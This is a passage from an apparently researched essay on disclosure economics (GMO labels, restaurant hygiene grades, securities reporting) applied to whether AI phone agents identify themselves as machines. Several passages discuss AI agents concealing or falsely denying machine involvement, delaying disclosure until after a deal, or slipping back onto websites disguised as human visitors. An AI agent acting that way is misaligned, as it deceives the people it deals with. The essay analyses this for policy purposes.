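Ippolito and Mathios called this kind of competition "unfolding". One company advertises that its food is low in fat, a rival advertises that its own is low in both fat and sodium, and shoppers begin to suspect any product that doesn't make both claims. The USDA Economic Research Service describes two cases in which this process is weaker. If every product in a category has the same fault, such as cholesterol in eggs, no seller in that category wants to mention it. And a company that pays to teach the public a general fact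 may also help its rivals. If one oat cereal advertises the benefits of oat bran, all oat cereals gain.

If a company with human callers paid to make the public suspicious of callers who don't identify themselves, it would also help every other business that employs people on the phone. And if nearly all of an industry's callers became machines, few companies would be left to point out the difference between human and machine callers.

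### What manufacturers changed

*Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* (Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff, 2007) argues that compulsory labels may at first affect what manufacturers make more than what consumers choose. A company that has to print an embarrassing number can change the recipe before many customers read the label. For instance, the trans fat content of new food products fell markedly between 2005 and 2010, after federal rules added trans fats to the nutrition panel.

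Some of the changes were unwelcome. Claims linking types of fat to heart disease largely disappeared from cooking-oil advertising after 1993, although the science behind them was sound. Progressive Grocer reported that nutrition labels burdened smaller, less well-equipped companies more. Dranove and Jin warn more generally that a firm may improve whatever it has to report and cut back on the rest. In their clearest example, after a US program began publishing some measures of nursing home quality, the published measures improved only insignificantly and the unpublished ones got worse.

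Deployers could adapt to a machine-disclosure mandate in similar ways. If the law covered only calls in which a machine speaks, a company could have a person read out the software's words. The tire shop owner would hear a human voice but would still be bargaining with an AI agent.

### Labels for what isn't there

Genetically modified (GM) ingredients are a closer parallel to machine callers than fat is. A GM label concerns how the food was made, shoppers can't taste the difference, and they disagree about whether it matters. *Consumer Purchasing Response to Genetically Engineered Labeling* (Thomas, Fan and Stevens, 2020) cites a 2018 survey in which 49% of Americans thought GM foods were worse for health, 44% thought they were neither better nor worse, and 5% thought they were better. In 2016, the US National Academies had reviewed more than 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence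 of a risk to health.

Companies that avoid GM ingredients began advertising this without any law requiring it. The Non-GMO Project, a US verification program, certifies products, which can then carry its seal. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021) reports that sales of products with a recognized non-GMO label exceeded $26 billion in 2019. A shopper who objects to genetic modification can buy those products and treat everything else as suspect, but this does little for a shopper who has never noticed the seal. Applied to phone calls, the same approach would certify human callers without requiring machines to disclose anything.

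Several large manufacturers that used GM ingredients announced nationwide labels only when Vermont was about to require labeling. Campbell's went first, in January 2016. General Mills, Kellogg's and Mars followed in March, days after the US Senate failed to pass a bill that would have blocked Vermont's law.

From July 1, 2016, Vermont required packaged food with more than 0.9% GM ingredients by weight to carry a plain statement such as "produced with genetic engineering". A manufacturer that broke the rule risked a fine of $1,000 per product per day, and it could leave the label off only if it had sworn statements from its suppliers or outside verification. The state thus made it possible to verify what a missing label meant, which unraveling is supposed to achieve through buyers' suspicion of sellers who don't disclose.

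Some manufacturers responded by giving distributors stickers to put on packages, and others stopped shipping to Vermont. According to press reports that Thomas and colleagues collected, 3,000 to 3,500 products were missing from one grocery chain, Price Chopper. Before the end of the month, President Obama signed a federal law that overrode Vermont's.

The federal replacement is easier to overlook. It uses the less familiar word "bioengineered" and, according to Thomas and colleagues, applies when detectable modified genetic material exceeds 5%. The agriculture department's December 2018 rules let manufacturers choose among a printed statement, an approved symbol, a QR code with a phone number, and an invitation to send a text message. Restaurants and very small manufacturers are exempt. Only shoppers who are already curious will scan a code, so that option has the same weakness as an AI agent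 that discloses it is a machine only when asked.

### What shoppers did in Vermont

Adalja and colleagues studied breakfast cereal sales at thousands of US grocery stores between 2012 and 2017. They found that Vermont's compulsory GM labels had no detectable effect on demand. Their explanation is that shoppers who wanted to avoid GM cereal were already using the non-GMO seal.

The debate over GMO labeling laws had a larger effect than the label itself. Several states debated similar measures, and the researchers used Google searches to track local interest. That interest was associated with about a third of the local uptake of new non-GMO cereals. The researchers estimate that 17 cereals introduced when interest peaked had an average market share of 0.65%, and would have had 0.46% without the extra interest. Interest rose even in states where voters rejected the measure. In Vermont, purchases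 of non-GMO cereal began to exceed those in comparable Maine counties after the bill first passed the state House in 2013, three years before labels were required.

Another possible reason the label had no effect is that few people noticed it. Manufacturers made the GM statement inconspicuous and did little to publicize it, and few people outside Vermont knew it existed. Sales would then have stayed the same whether or not the voluntary seal had worked. Awareness was higher in Vermont, so the result there is more persuasive, but it doesn't show that a prominent label would also have had no effect.

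Thomas and colleagues got a different result when they studied a wider range of groceries. They compared Vermont with Oregon and Washington rather than neighboring New Hampshire, partly because New Hampshire shares wholesalers and local news with Vermont, as Grow's *Natural Selections* explains. In July 2016, sales of non-GMO and organic products rose in Vermont, and sales of Campbell's GM-labeled soups fell. After the federal law took over, all three moved back towards their earlier levels, though soup sales remained lower than before.

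Non-GMO and organic food may have gained partly because shoppers had fewer conventional products to choose from. But Campbell's should also have gained from its rivals' absence, so the soup result suggests that some buyers did react to the label. That result covers only one company's soups during one month of a law that many manufacturers expected Congress to overturn, so for predicting how a lasting mandate would work, it is weaker evidence than the cereal study.

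The effect of the debate may be the more useful finding for AI agents. Even if the bill fails, a public argument about machine callers could make more receivers aware that a caller may be a machine, and so lower the disclosure penalty. That would help callers who can prove they are human, as the GMO debate helped companies with a non-GMO seal. But a suspicious tire shop owner has no equivalent of the seal that cereal shoppers could look for.

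### When the label reads as a warning

Opponents of mandatory GM labels argued that shoppers would read them as an official warning. People expect governments to require labels on dangerous things, so they may infer danger from the requirement itself. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and other scientific bodies opposed the labels. A voluntary non-GMO seal can also imply that other food is worse, but shoppers know the claim comes from someone selling a product.

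In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) tested this objection with 7,871 survey responses. They compared Vermonters with people elsewhere in the US before and after labels appeared, and reported that the labels cut opposition by 19%. They suggest that a label may make people feel more in control or trust the seller more. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most opposed or concerned.

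| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016, after labels appeared | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

The 19% figure depends on a model that allows opposition to follow a separate trend in each place. A simple before-and-after comparison gives a relative fall of 0.28 points, or about 8% calculated the same way. Average opposition in Vermont had also jumped just before the law took effect, and by March 2017 it was almost back to its 2014 level. Vermonters told interviewers by phone whether they supported or opposed GM food, while respondents to the national survey reported online how worried they were about it as a health hazard. The comparison works only if answers to both questions would otherwise have changed in parallel.

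These problems weaken the claim that labels made people friendlier to GM food. The narrower finding that labels didn't make people more hostile is less affected, because Vermont's average opposition was lower in both surveys after the labels appeared than in any survey before. The fall in soup sales doesn't contradict this, since some people who already disliked GM food may have used the label to avoid it while other people's opinions stayed the same.

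A warning effect would make receivers value machine callers less, which would raise the disclosure penalty for deployers who comply. Vermont's experience gives some reason to think that a short factual statement can avoid this. But Vermonters had been hearing about GM food for more than two years before they saw the label, and they could read it in their own time. A shop owner who hears "this is an automated system" for the first time has a few seconds to decide whether to hang up.

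## Hygiene ratings in restaurant windows

A food maker has to measure the fat in its own product and design its own label, but a restaurant owner with a hygiene rating only has to put a sticker or card in the window. An inspector has already checked the kitchen, and the authorities supply the sticker or card. The information is verifiable and disclosing it takes almost no money or effort, so unraveling should work here if it works anywhere.

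### England's empty windows

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, inspectors rate the hygiene of food businesses from 0 ("urgent improvement necessary") to 5 ("very good"). Anyone can look up a rating online. Wales has required businesses to display theirs since 2013 and Northern Ireland since 2016, but in England the owner can choose. In late 2025, mystery shoppers working for the UK's Food Standards Agency visited 1,336 outlets. They found a rating sticker at 95% of those in Wales, 92% in Northern Ireland and 70% in England.

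Voluntary display in England has grown a good deal from 55% in 2017. But lower-rated outlets, where customers would want to see a sticker, are less likely to display one. In England, 81% of outlets with a 5 displayed it, compared with 51% of those with a 4 and 29% of those with a 3. Of the 20 English outlets in the sample rated 0 to 2, only one displayed a sticker. In Wales and Northern Ireland, display hardly varied with the rating, and 20 of 25 low-rated outlets had a sticker.

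The theory predicts the order of these figures but not their size. Unraveling should lead an owner with a 4 to display it too. Yet in the agency's telephone survey, 47% of English businesses said that only a 5 was good enough to display. They seem to compare a 4 with a neighboring business's 5 rather than with displaying no rating.

Businesses that don't display their rating may not lose much by it. In the telephone survey, 77% of English businesses held a 5. If about a fifth of those have no sticker up, they make up roughly half of all English businesses without one, while outlets rated 0 to 2 make up less than a tenth. On these figures, the average rating of a business with no sticker is about 4. A customer who guessed this correctly would treat a restaurant showing no rating much like one showing a 4.

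Many owners with a 5 don't display it, which is puzzling. The agency asked 73 English businesses without a visible sticker for their reasons. The most common were having nowhere suitable to put it (26%), never having received one (18%) and thinking it irrelevant to the business (12%). A fifth said a better rating would encourage them to display it, and 8% said a legal requirement would. Some of these answers may be excuses, but an owner with a 5 has no bad rating to hide. Each top-rated restaurant without a sticker makes a missing sticker look a little less suspicious, which helps restaurants that are hiding a 1. Similarly, human callers who don't think to say they are human make it less suspicious when a machine caller doesn't disclose that it is a machine.

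Owners also overstate how much they disclose. In England, 86% of businesses said their sticker was clearly visible, but shoppers found one at only 70%. Survey figures for how many deployers say they disclose their AI agents are probably too high by a similar margin.

Businesses in Wales and Northern Ireland must display a sticker and also tell their rating to anyone who asks, in person or by phone. Welsh takeaway menus must remind customers that they have a right to ask, which addresses the main weakness of disclosure on request, that it depends on customers asking. But disclosure has not spread to places the display rules don't cover. Only 8% of Welsh businesses with a website showed their rating on it, about the same as in England. A law that made AI agents identify themselves on the phone might likewise do little to increase disclosure in emails.

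### Stickers from an earlier inspection

Only about 3% of English outlets have a rating of 0 to 2, so the main audit covered too few of them to support many conclusions. The agency therefore sent shoppers to 413 of these outlets in a separate audit. They found stickers at 71, which the agency reports as 18%. Only one of the 71 stickers was valid, showing a 2 at a business rated 2.

Of the 71 outlets, 42% displayed a rating of 5 and 37% a 4. Nearly all the stickers were easy to see. When the agency checked its records, most of the invalid stickers appeared to come from an inspection before the outlet's rating fell.

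Even without forgery, the assumption that senders cannot lie can fail, because a restaurant can display an old sticker that was accurate when the inspector issued it. The audit doesn't show how many owners left the old sticker up on purpose. Some may have forgotten it or never received the new one, but customers see a 5 whatever the reason.

Low-rated outlets probably account for fewer than one in 100 of the stickers on display in England, and 95% of stickers in the main audit matched the official record. A customer who trusts a 5 will usually be right, but she will be wrong mainly about the kitchens she would most want to avoid. In those cases an old sticker is worse than no sticker, just as a false denial of machine involvement is worse than saying nothing.

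Compulsory display seems to make the stickers more accurate as well as more common. The main audit found 20 low-rated outlets in Wales and Northern Ireland displaying a sticker. Only five low-rated outlets across all three countries had an invalid sticker, so at least 15 of those 20 had a valid one. The numbers are small, but this is very different from one in 71.

A company could mislead callers in the same way with a statement that was true when written. Its website might promise that "you'll always speak to a person" and still say so after the company buys an AI agent a year later. A certificate for human callers would go out of date just as easily unless the certifier kept checking. The signature that ChatGPT Agent sends to websites avoids this problem because the site checks it with each request.

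### Maricopa County

In October 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, began offering restaurants a letter grade from A to D. An inspector arrives unannounced and, before starting, asks the manager whether she wants a grade, which the county would post online. If she agrees, the restaurant also gets a card, which it doesn't have to display. If she declines, the county's website lists the restaurant as "not participating". The site still publishes every violation and the chart for converting violations into a grade, so a customer could work out the grade with one more click and some arithmetic.

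*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) examined about 65,000 of these inspections. Only 58% led to a posted grade, and the share fell slightly over the first 18 months. Of the inspections where the manager declined a grade, 49% would have earned an A.

Managers could make a reasonable guess at their next grade, although they had to choose whether to post it before the inspection and some may have been unsure how it would go. A restaurant with an A at one inspection had a 73% chance of an A at the next. Managers' choices were also related to results they hadn't yet seen. Among restaurants that had posted an A the previous time, 87% of those about to get another A agreed to post, compared with 73% of those about to get a B.

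Across all inspections, managers agreed to post 66% of As, 49% of Bs and 30% of Cs and Ds, roughly as the theory predicts. Splitting each grade in two, using each restaurant's latest inspection, produced a surprising result.

| Inspection result | Share of managers who had agreed to post |
|---|---|
| A with no violations | 60% |
| A with one to three minor violations | 67% |
| Stronger B | 47% |
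| Weaker B | 42% |
| Stronger C or D | 30% |
| Weaker C or D | 23% |

Within the lower grades, cleaner restaurants disclosed more. Among the As, the spotless restaurants disclosed less than those with a few faults.

### Why the best might stay silent

Bederson and colleagues explain this with countersignaling, a theory that Feltovich, Harbaugh and To published in 2002. It applies when a grade is too coarse to separate the best from the good, and customers have another, less reliable source of information. In Maricopa that source was Yelp, a website where customers review restaurants.

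Suppose a spotless restaurant and a good one would both get an A, while a mediocre one would get a B. The spotless restaurant expects excellent reviews, so it can leave its grade out of the window to show that it doesn't need one. The good restaurant may get excellent or middling reviews. It posts its A because, if the reviews are middling, only the grade will distinguish it from the mediocre restaurant. The researchers mention that some economics professors similarly avoid calling themselves "Doctor" or "Professor" in their voicemail greetings.

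The Yelp data fit this account. Among A restaurants listed on the site, 46% of those that declined to post their rating had more than 60 reviews, compared with 23% of those that posted. Those that declined also had better reviews. The A restaurants that posted were much closer in Yelp popularity to B restaurants than to the A restaurants that did not post.

The researchers also tested several other explanations:

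- **Cost.** Posting was free, but the manager might be out, or staff might find it easier to say no. This could explain why many restaurants stayed silent, and why better grades disclosed more. It doesn't explain why spotless restaurants disclosed less than slightly weaker ones.
- **Fear of a bad result.** A cautious manager with an erratic record should be more likely to decline. In fact, the A restaurants that posted had slightly more erratic records than those that didn't.
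- **Fear of setting a precedent.** A restaurant that posts an A today may look bad if it declines next time, so it might prefer never to start, or to stop once it has an A on record. But restaurants whose last posted grade was an A were much more likely to post again. This test is weaker than it looks, because managers who like posting will tend to keep doing it.
- **Public attention.** Restaurants that inspectors visited in the first three months, when the scheme was in the news, were still disclosing more at their latest inspection (58% against 52%). But nothing suggests that customers paid less attention to spotless restaurants than to other As.
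- **What customers already knew.** A restaurant with a fine reputation may see no point in posting a grade. That should apply to well-reviewed B restaurants too, and good reviews had no such effect on them.

Restaurants with more competitors in the same ZIP code disclosed their ratings less, the opposite of what one might expect if competition encouraged disclosure, though this is only a correlation.

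Countersignaling is therefore the best available explanation for why spotless restaurants disclosed less often than other A-rated ones, but it explains very little of the nondisclosure overall. Even if spotless restaurants had disclosed at the same rate as the other As, the county's overall disclosure rate would have risen by less than five percentage points. Bederson and colleagues say they can't explain why a third of the weaker As didn't post their ratings, even though posting was free. The theory also requires customers to visit the county's website, see "not participating", and connect it with the restaurant's glowing reviews, and the researchers concede that nobody knows whether customers do this.

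On the phone, a caller can countersignal only if she can be recognized some other way. A customer of ten years who calls the tire shop doesn't say she is human, and it would sound odd if she did, because the owner knows her voice. He doesn't know a stranger's voice, so a stranger has more reason to offer proof. But if regular customers never show a credential, the owner gets used to calls without one and is less likely to notice when a stranger doesn't offer one.

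### The Los Angeles grade cards

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within two months, the county had introduced grade cards for restaurant windows. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, while lower scores appeared on the card as numbers. Each of the 88 cities in the county could choose whether to adopt the rule that made display compulsory, and many took months to do so. Until a city adopted it, restaurants there received the same inspections and cards but could decide whether to display them.

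This allowed Jin and Leslie to compare the two arrangements in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. After adjusting for changes in the scoring rules, they found that the cards raised inspection scores by 4.40 points where display was compulsory and by 3.25 points where it was voluntary. The 1.15-point gap was only weakly significant, and it was not significant in another analysis they ran.

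Restaurants behaved almost as if voluntary display were compulsory, as unraveling predicts, but Jin and Leslie caution that this is not strong evidence for or against unraveling. Most cities made display compulsory within the year, so restaurants that expected the change had good reason to clean up in advance. The data also covered scores, revenue and hospital admissions, not which restaurants displayed their cards, so kitchens could have become cleaner even if many restaurants did not display them.

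The revenue figures suggest that some did. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by about 1% at C restaurants. Under voluntary display, A restaurants gained 3.3%, with no detectable difference between them and B or C restaurants.

Their explanation is that customers misunderstood why some restaurants had no card. News reports had stressed that display was compulsory without mentioning the cities where it wasn't. Someone who saw no card could easily assume that the inspector hadn't visited yet, and a restaurant with a B could take advantage of this by not displaying its card.

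A patchwork of rules for AI agents could mislead people in the same way. If the tire shop owner has read that AI callers must identify themselves, he may assume that any caller who doesn't is human. He would be wrong if the caller was an AI that the rule didn't cover, or one whose deployer ignored the rule. Publicity about a mandate could make him less suspicious of such callers, at least until enforcement improved.

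Before 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles could have put up a poster with their latest inspection score, but apparently none did. Jin and Leslie suggest that this was because they lacked a standard format. A homemade poster reading "87" means little to a customer who has never seen another score, while a B is easy to compare with the A across the street. A standard phrase or tone at the start of a call might similarly help AI agents disclose that they are machines, even if its use were optional.

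### The dispute over hospital admissions

In the best-known result from Los Angeles, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory grade cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Officials and commentators elsewhere cited this figure when arguing for their own grading schemes.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records from five years to 26. The researchers found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California just before the original study period began. The outbreak was linked to contaminated eggs, and cases were already falling well before the first grade card. In 1998, reported salmonella cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. When the researchers applied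 the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California, they found the same "effect" of grade cards in counties where grading hadn't changed. When they compared Los Angeles with those counties in a corrected model, the effect disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply with the same title. They reported that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen markedly compared with central and Northern California, though not compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grade cards might have improved hygiene in the neighboring counties too.

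In a rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) added two earlier years to the reply's tests. With those years included, Los Angeles and Northern California were already on different paths before the cards arrived, so Northern California was a poor comparison. They also doubted that the benefits could have spread so far. San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York, and the supposed effect appeared across the whole region in the first three months of 1998, when most Los Angeles restaurants hadn't yet received a card.

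The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, so the 20% figure should no longer count as evidence that grade cards prevent illness. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and say they have no evidence against them. But without the fall in illness as evidence, it is harder to tell whether the higher scores came from cleaner kitchens or more generous inspectors.

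### Generous grades

Los Angeles inspectors probably became more generous. Scores were spread smoothly before the cards, but afterwards they spiked sharply at exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A, whether display was compulsory or voluntary. Jin and Leslie think the more likely explanation is that inspectors overlooked a fault when a restaurant was a point or two short, not that restaurants cleaned just enough to reach 90.

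Some of the improvement was probably real. Faults in the building, such as poor ventilation or broken washbasins, fell by 19%. An inspector can't easily ignore those, because a colleague may notice them on the next visit.

The grades are doubtful outside Los Angeles too. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant got an A. New York's grades varied more, but a good score there did not meaningfully predict how clean the restaurant would be later. Resolving disputes over grades also took time that the city's inspectors could have spent on more serious hazards.

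When nearly every restaurant has an A, customers learn very little from the cards in the windows. For AI agents, this is a serious risk with claims about how closely humans supervise them, but less of a risk with the plain statement that a machine is calling, which is either true or false. If shop owners gave better treatment to agents labeled "human-supervised", deployers would do the least that qualified for the label, and a lenient certifier might accept one employee watching 200 calls at once. The tire shop owner would hear the label on almost every call and still not know whether anyone had approved the $560.

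## Company financial reports

Companies withhold bad news even from investors, who should be better than shoppers or diners at noticing what a seller leaves out because many of them do it for a living. Auditors check company accounts, courts punish false ones, and investors can lower a company's share price by as much as they think its silence warrants. Accounting researchers have two main explanations for why companies still withhold bad news, and neither requires investors to be naive.

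### When disclosure has a cost

Verrecchia's 1983 explanation is that disclosure is costly to the company. The cost may be an accountant's fee, but it is often the business lost when rivals learn the company's secrets.

Suppose companies are worth anything from 0 to 1, all values equally likely, and disclosing costs c. Investors pay what they expect a company to be worth. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derives the general version, which becomes short with these numbers:

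1. A better company gains more from disclosing, so there is a cutoff, T. Companies worth more than T disclose and the rest stay silent.
2. Silent companies are worth between 0 and T, so investors pay T/2 for each.
3. A company worth exactly T does equally well either way. Disclosing brings it T − c and silence brings it T/2, so T = 2c.

If the disclosure cost c is 0.1, companies worth less than 0.2 stay silent and investors pay 0.1 for them. A company worth 0.15 would have 0.05 left after disclosing, which is less than the 0.1 it gets by staying silent, so it doesn't disclose even though investors know why companies stay silent. If c is 0.5 or more, no company discloses.

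Machine disclosure is nearly free, but human callers might have to pay to prove they are human. Suppose a credential costs $10 per call and the tire shop's discounts are still $80 for a human and $20 for a machine. If no other human has a credential, a human caller who buys one gains, before its cost, $60 times the share of callers who are machines, so she will buy it only if machines make up more than a sixth of callers.

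Below a sixth, the outcome depends on what other people do. If every other human shows a credential, the owner will assume she is a machine unless she shows one too. Smith proves that when the cost model has two possible outcomes, no sender is worse off in the one with less disclosure. So human callers have a good reason not to start buying credentials while machines are rare, although a credential would be easier to introduce before the machines arrive.

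### When the company may not know

Dye suggested another explanation in 1985, and Jung and Kwon developed it further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, and a manager with no news cannot prove there is none.

Suppose disclosure is free and a manager learns the company's value with probability p. Companies whose managers don't know make up 1 − p of the total and are worth 1/2 on average. Those whose managers are hiding a value below T make up pT of the total and are worth T/2 on average. Investors pay the average for the two groups together:

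[(1 − p)/2 + pT²/2] / [(1 − p) + pT]

A manager whose company is worth exactly T must do equally well by disclosing, so this price equals T. Multiplying out gives pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

T = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

When p is 3/4, T is 1/3. Out of 12 companies, three have managers who don't know the company's value and so stay silent. These three are worth 1/2 on average. Of the nine whose managers do know, three are worth less than 1/3 and also stay silent. These three are worth 1/6 on average, so the six silent companies together average 1/3.

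| Managers who know the value | Those who know and hide it | Silent companies whose managers really don't know |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 71% |
| 75% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 24% | 32% |
| 99% | 9% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | none silent |

Even when only one manager in 100 lacks the information, about nine others can withhold it because investors can't tell them apart from that one. Verrecchia (2001) points out in *Essays on Disclosure* that this uncertainty has much the same effect as a disclosure cost.

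The two models suit different kinds of news. Smith asks how a company could have no useful information about its own earnings, and thinks the cost of disclosure is the likelier reason for withholding when managers clearly know the facts, as when they black out parts of a contract. The model in which managers may have no information suits a drug company awaiting trial results, because outsiders don't know when the results arrive.

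### Deployers that don't keep records

A business may not know about all the AI used in its name. Its staff may paste customers' emails into a chatbot and send back the answers, or an outside call center may switch to software without telling its clients. If a customer asks whether a machine was involved, the business can honestly say it doesn't know, but a business that does know can falsely say the same.

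Suppose 50 of 100 suppliers use AI to answer customers, and 60 of the 100 keep reliable records, 30 with AI and 30 without. The 30 without AI show their records. The other 70 prove nothing, and only 20 of them use people. A customer who reasons correctly gives each of the 70 a 29% chance of using people. At the tire shop's values of $80 for people and $20 for AI, the customer treats each as worth about $37, so a supplier that knows it uses AI gains $17 by staying silent.

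A deployer can also choose not to know about its own AI use. Verrecchia describes models in which managers do best by committing never to acquire information, because having it would tempt them into costly disclosures. A deployer that expects awkward questions has a simpler reason not to keep records. A mandate that covered only the AI use a business knew about would strengthen that reason.

Compulsory records would help, but less than one might hope. In the table, raising the share of managers who are informed from 75% to 90% lowers the share of informed managers who hide bad news only from 33% to 24%.

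### Auditors and lawsuits

Both models still assume that senders cannot lie. Verrecchia says researchers usually justify this by pointing to lawsuits and the damage a lie would do to a manager's career. He finds the assumption realistic where audited accounts can later confirm what the manager said, but less so for forecasts.

In other models, a manager can say anything without penalty. Investors then have to decide how much to believe, and they usually learn only part of what he knows.

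Compulsory accounts can make voluntary statements more believable. If a chief executive predicts in March that the year will be good, the audited figures will eventually show whether she was right. Verrecchia cites work by Gigler and Hemmer, who call this the "confirmatory role" of mandatory disclosure.

No such figures become available after a phone call. A law could fill this gap without requiring callers to disclose whether they are human. If deployers had to keep call logs that an auditor could inspect, a company that falsely promised human callers would risk being caught, and customers would have more reason to believe such promises.

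However, *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) models companies that have a legal duty to disclose important information and still weigh the likely damages against the benefit of hiding it. A deployer could do the same with a fine for failing to identify its agents, especially if it thinks nobody will check.

### Before and after the securities laws

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required companies listed on US stock exchanges to publish regular financial reports. Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) found that before the Act, nearly all companies on the New York Stock Exchange published a balance sheet and their net income, but only 62% published their sales and 54% the cost of the goods they sold.

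These omissions fit the cost model fairly well. A customer or rival who knows a company's sales and costs can work out its profit margin, then demand a discount or enter the same business. The disclosures are harder to attribute to unraveling, because the exchange had its own private reporting rules, similar to Amazon's demand that browser agents identify themselves.

Benston also compared the share prices of companies that had already disclosed their sales with those of companies that the Act forced to do so. He found no clear benefit to investors from the new requirement. But if the Act made people trust the whole stock market more, both groups would have gained, and his comparison would not have shown it.

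The Securities Acts Amendments of 1964 extended the 1934 requirements to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter" (through dealers instead of on an exchange). Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared the companies that had to change most with listed companies that already met the rules. From the time the law was first proposed until it took effect, the newly covered companies' shares returned 11.5% to 22.1% more, after adjustments for company size and share price relative to book value. Their shares also rose about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply.

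The gain suggests that investors had not already inferred everything from these companies' silence, since the law would otherwise have added little. But part of the gain may have come from managers running the companies more in shareholders' interests once they had to report regularly. Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came at the expense of insiders, who had profited from secrecy.

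Managers passed up this large gain because shareholders would have received most of it, while the managers would have given up some of their freedom. A manager who disclosed voluntarily one year could also stop the next, whereas the law committed him to continue. AI agents raise the same problem when the party that controls disclosure isn't the one that benefits from it. A driver might prefer an honest call because she wants to keep using the tire shop, but the calling service writes the script and may care only about the $80.

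### Companies that left

Many companies left the OTC Bulletin Board, a US quotation system for shares not listed on an exchange, when disclosure became a condition of staying. According to *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004), published by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a rule phased in over the year to June 2000 removed any company that didn't file up-to-date financial reports with regulators. Brokers could still quote removed companies elsewhere, such as on the "pink sheets", which had looser requirements.

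Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, studied a rule that required companies on the Bulletin Board to file financial reports. They found that the cost of reporting forced smaller companies off the Bulletin Board. Shares in companies that began reporting and stayed became easier to trade. Shares in companies that had already been filing reports also became easier to trade, and their prices rose. The rule hadn't changed these companies' own reporting, so they probably benefited from being in a market where everyone else reported.

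A similar rule took effect for the pink sheets in September 2021. Shortly beforehand, Price and McCrank (2021), in *U.S. 'pink sheets' in shakeup*, reported that as many as 2,000 companies could disappear from that market because they didn't publish current financial information. OTC Markets, which runs the market, reported in *Amended SEC Rule 15c2-11 Impact* (2021) that nearly 1,000 companies signed up to publish information that year, while 2,247 securities whose issuers had published none moved to a restricted tier, where brokers could quote them only to fill customers' orders. Those securities had accounted for less than 5% of dollar trading volume.

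Stanford Law School's *When Disclosure Pays* reports that even complying companies with no revenue or growing losses had unusually high returns compared with non-disclosing companies in the restricted tier. Investors seem to have rewarded the commitment to disclose, or the continued access to ordinary trading, more than the contents of the reports.

Other companies stopped reporting by choice, which investors call "going dark". Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008) found that these departures spiked after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made reporting more expensive. Share prices fell sharply when companies went dark. Many of the companies had poor prospects or couldn't afford the new costs, but the researchers also found signs that some controlling insiders wanted less scrutiny.

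Investors responded to this silence much as the theory predicts, but it was easier for them to notice than it is for people answering phones. A company that goes dark stops publishing reports it used to publish. The tire shop owner would notice a missing disclosure only if he was used to hearing one.

A phone network or large website could likewise require identification for access. The evidence from company reports suggests that deployers who stayed would benefit when those who wouldn't identify themselves left. But investors can see which tier a share trades in, while an agent that left a website's official channel for AI agents could return through an ordinary browser and look like another human visitor.

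### Bad news comes later

Companies that must report every quarter can still choose when to reveal what they learn in between. If managers let good news leak out early and save up bad news, investors should be more surprised when the bad news arrives. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, found that share prices reacted more strongly to announcements of bad news than of good news. They concluded that managers on average delay bad news, though the size of a price reaction doesn't show how long the delay lasts.

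The test is indirect, since investors might react more strongly to bad news even when it comes promptly. Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, tried to measure what managers were hiding. They used "residual short interest", the part of investors' bets against a company that other factors don't explain, as a sign of private bad news. Companies with higher residual short interest disclosed less bad news in their earnings guidance and in filings about important events.

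Yet managers often volunteer bad news, and Smith cites research showing that they do so more often than the standard models can explain. He suggests that some want a reputation for candor and others fear lawsuits over late disclosure. Both motives are stronger for a company that will face the same investors next quarter than for a calling service that will never phone the tire shop again.

A deployer can delay disclosure too, for example by letting its agent settle the price before identifying itself as an AI in the confirmation email. A survey that recorded only whether the deployer disclosed would count this as disclosure.

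### When software reads the disclosure

Investors increasingly use AI to read what companies publish. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* argues that this can discourage disclosure, although one might expect it to encourage disclosure because software can look through far more documents than a human analyst.

In its model, a human reader sometimes misses a disclosure, while an AI reader catches every disclosure but sometimes reports one the company didn't make. A company with bad news can then stay silent and hope the AI invents something better. Investors know that some apparent disclosures are false, so they give less credit to real ones. Both effects make disclosure less attractive.

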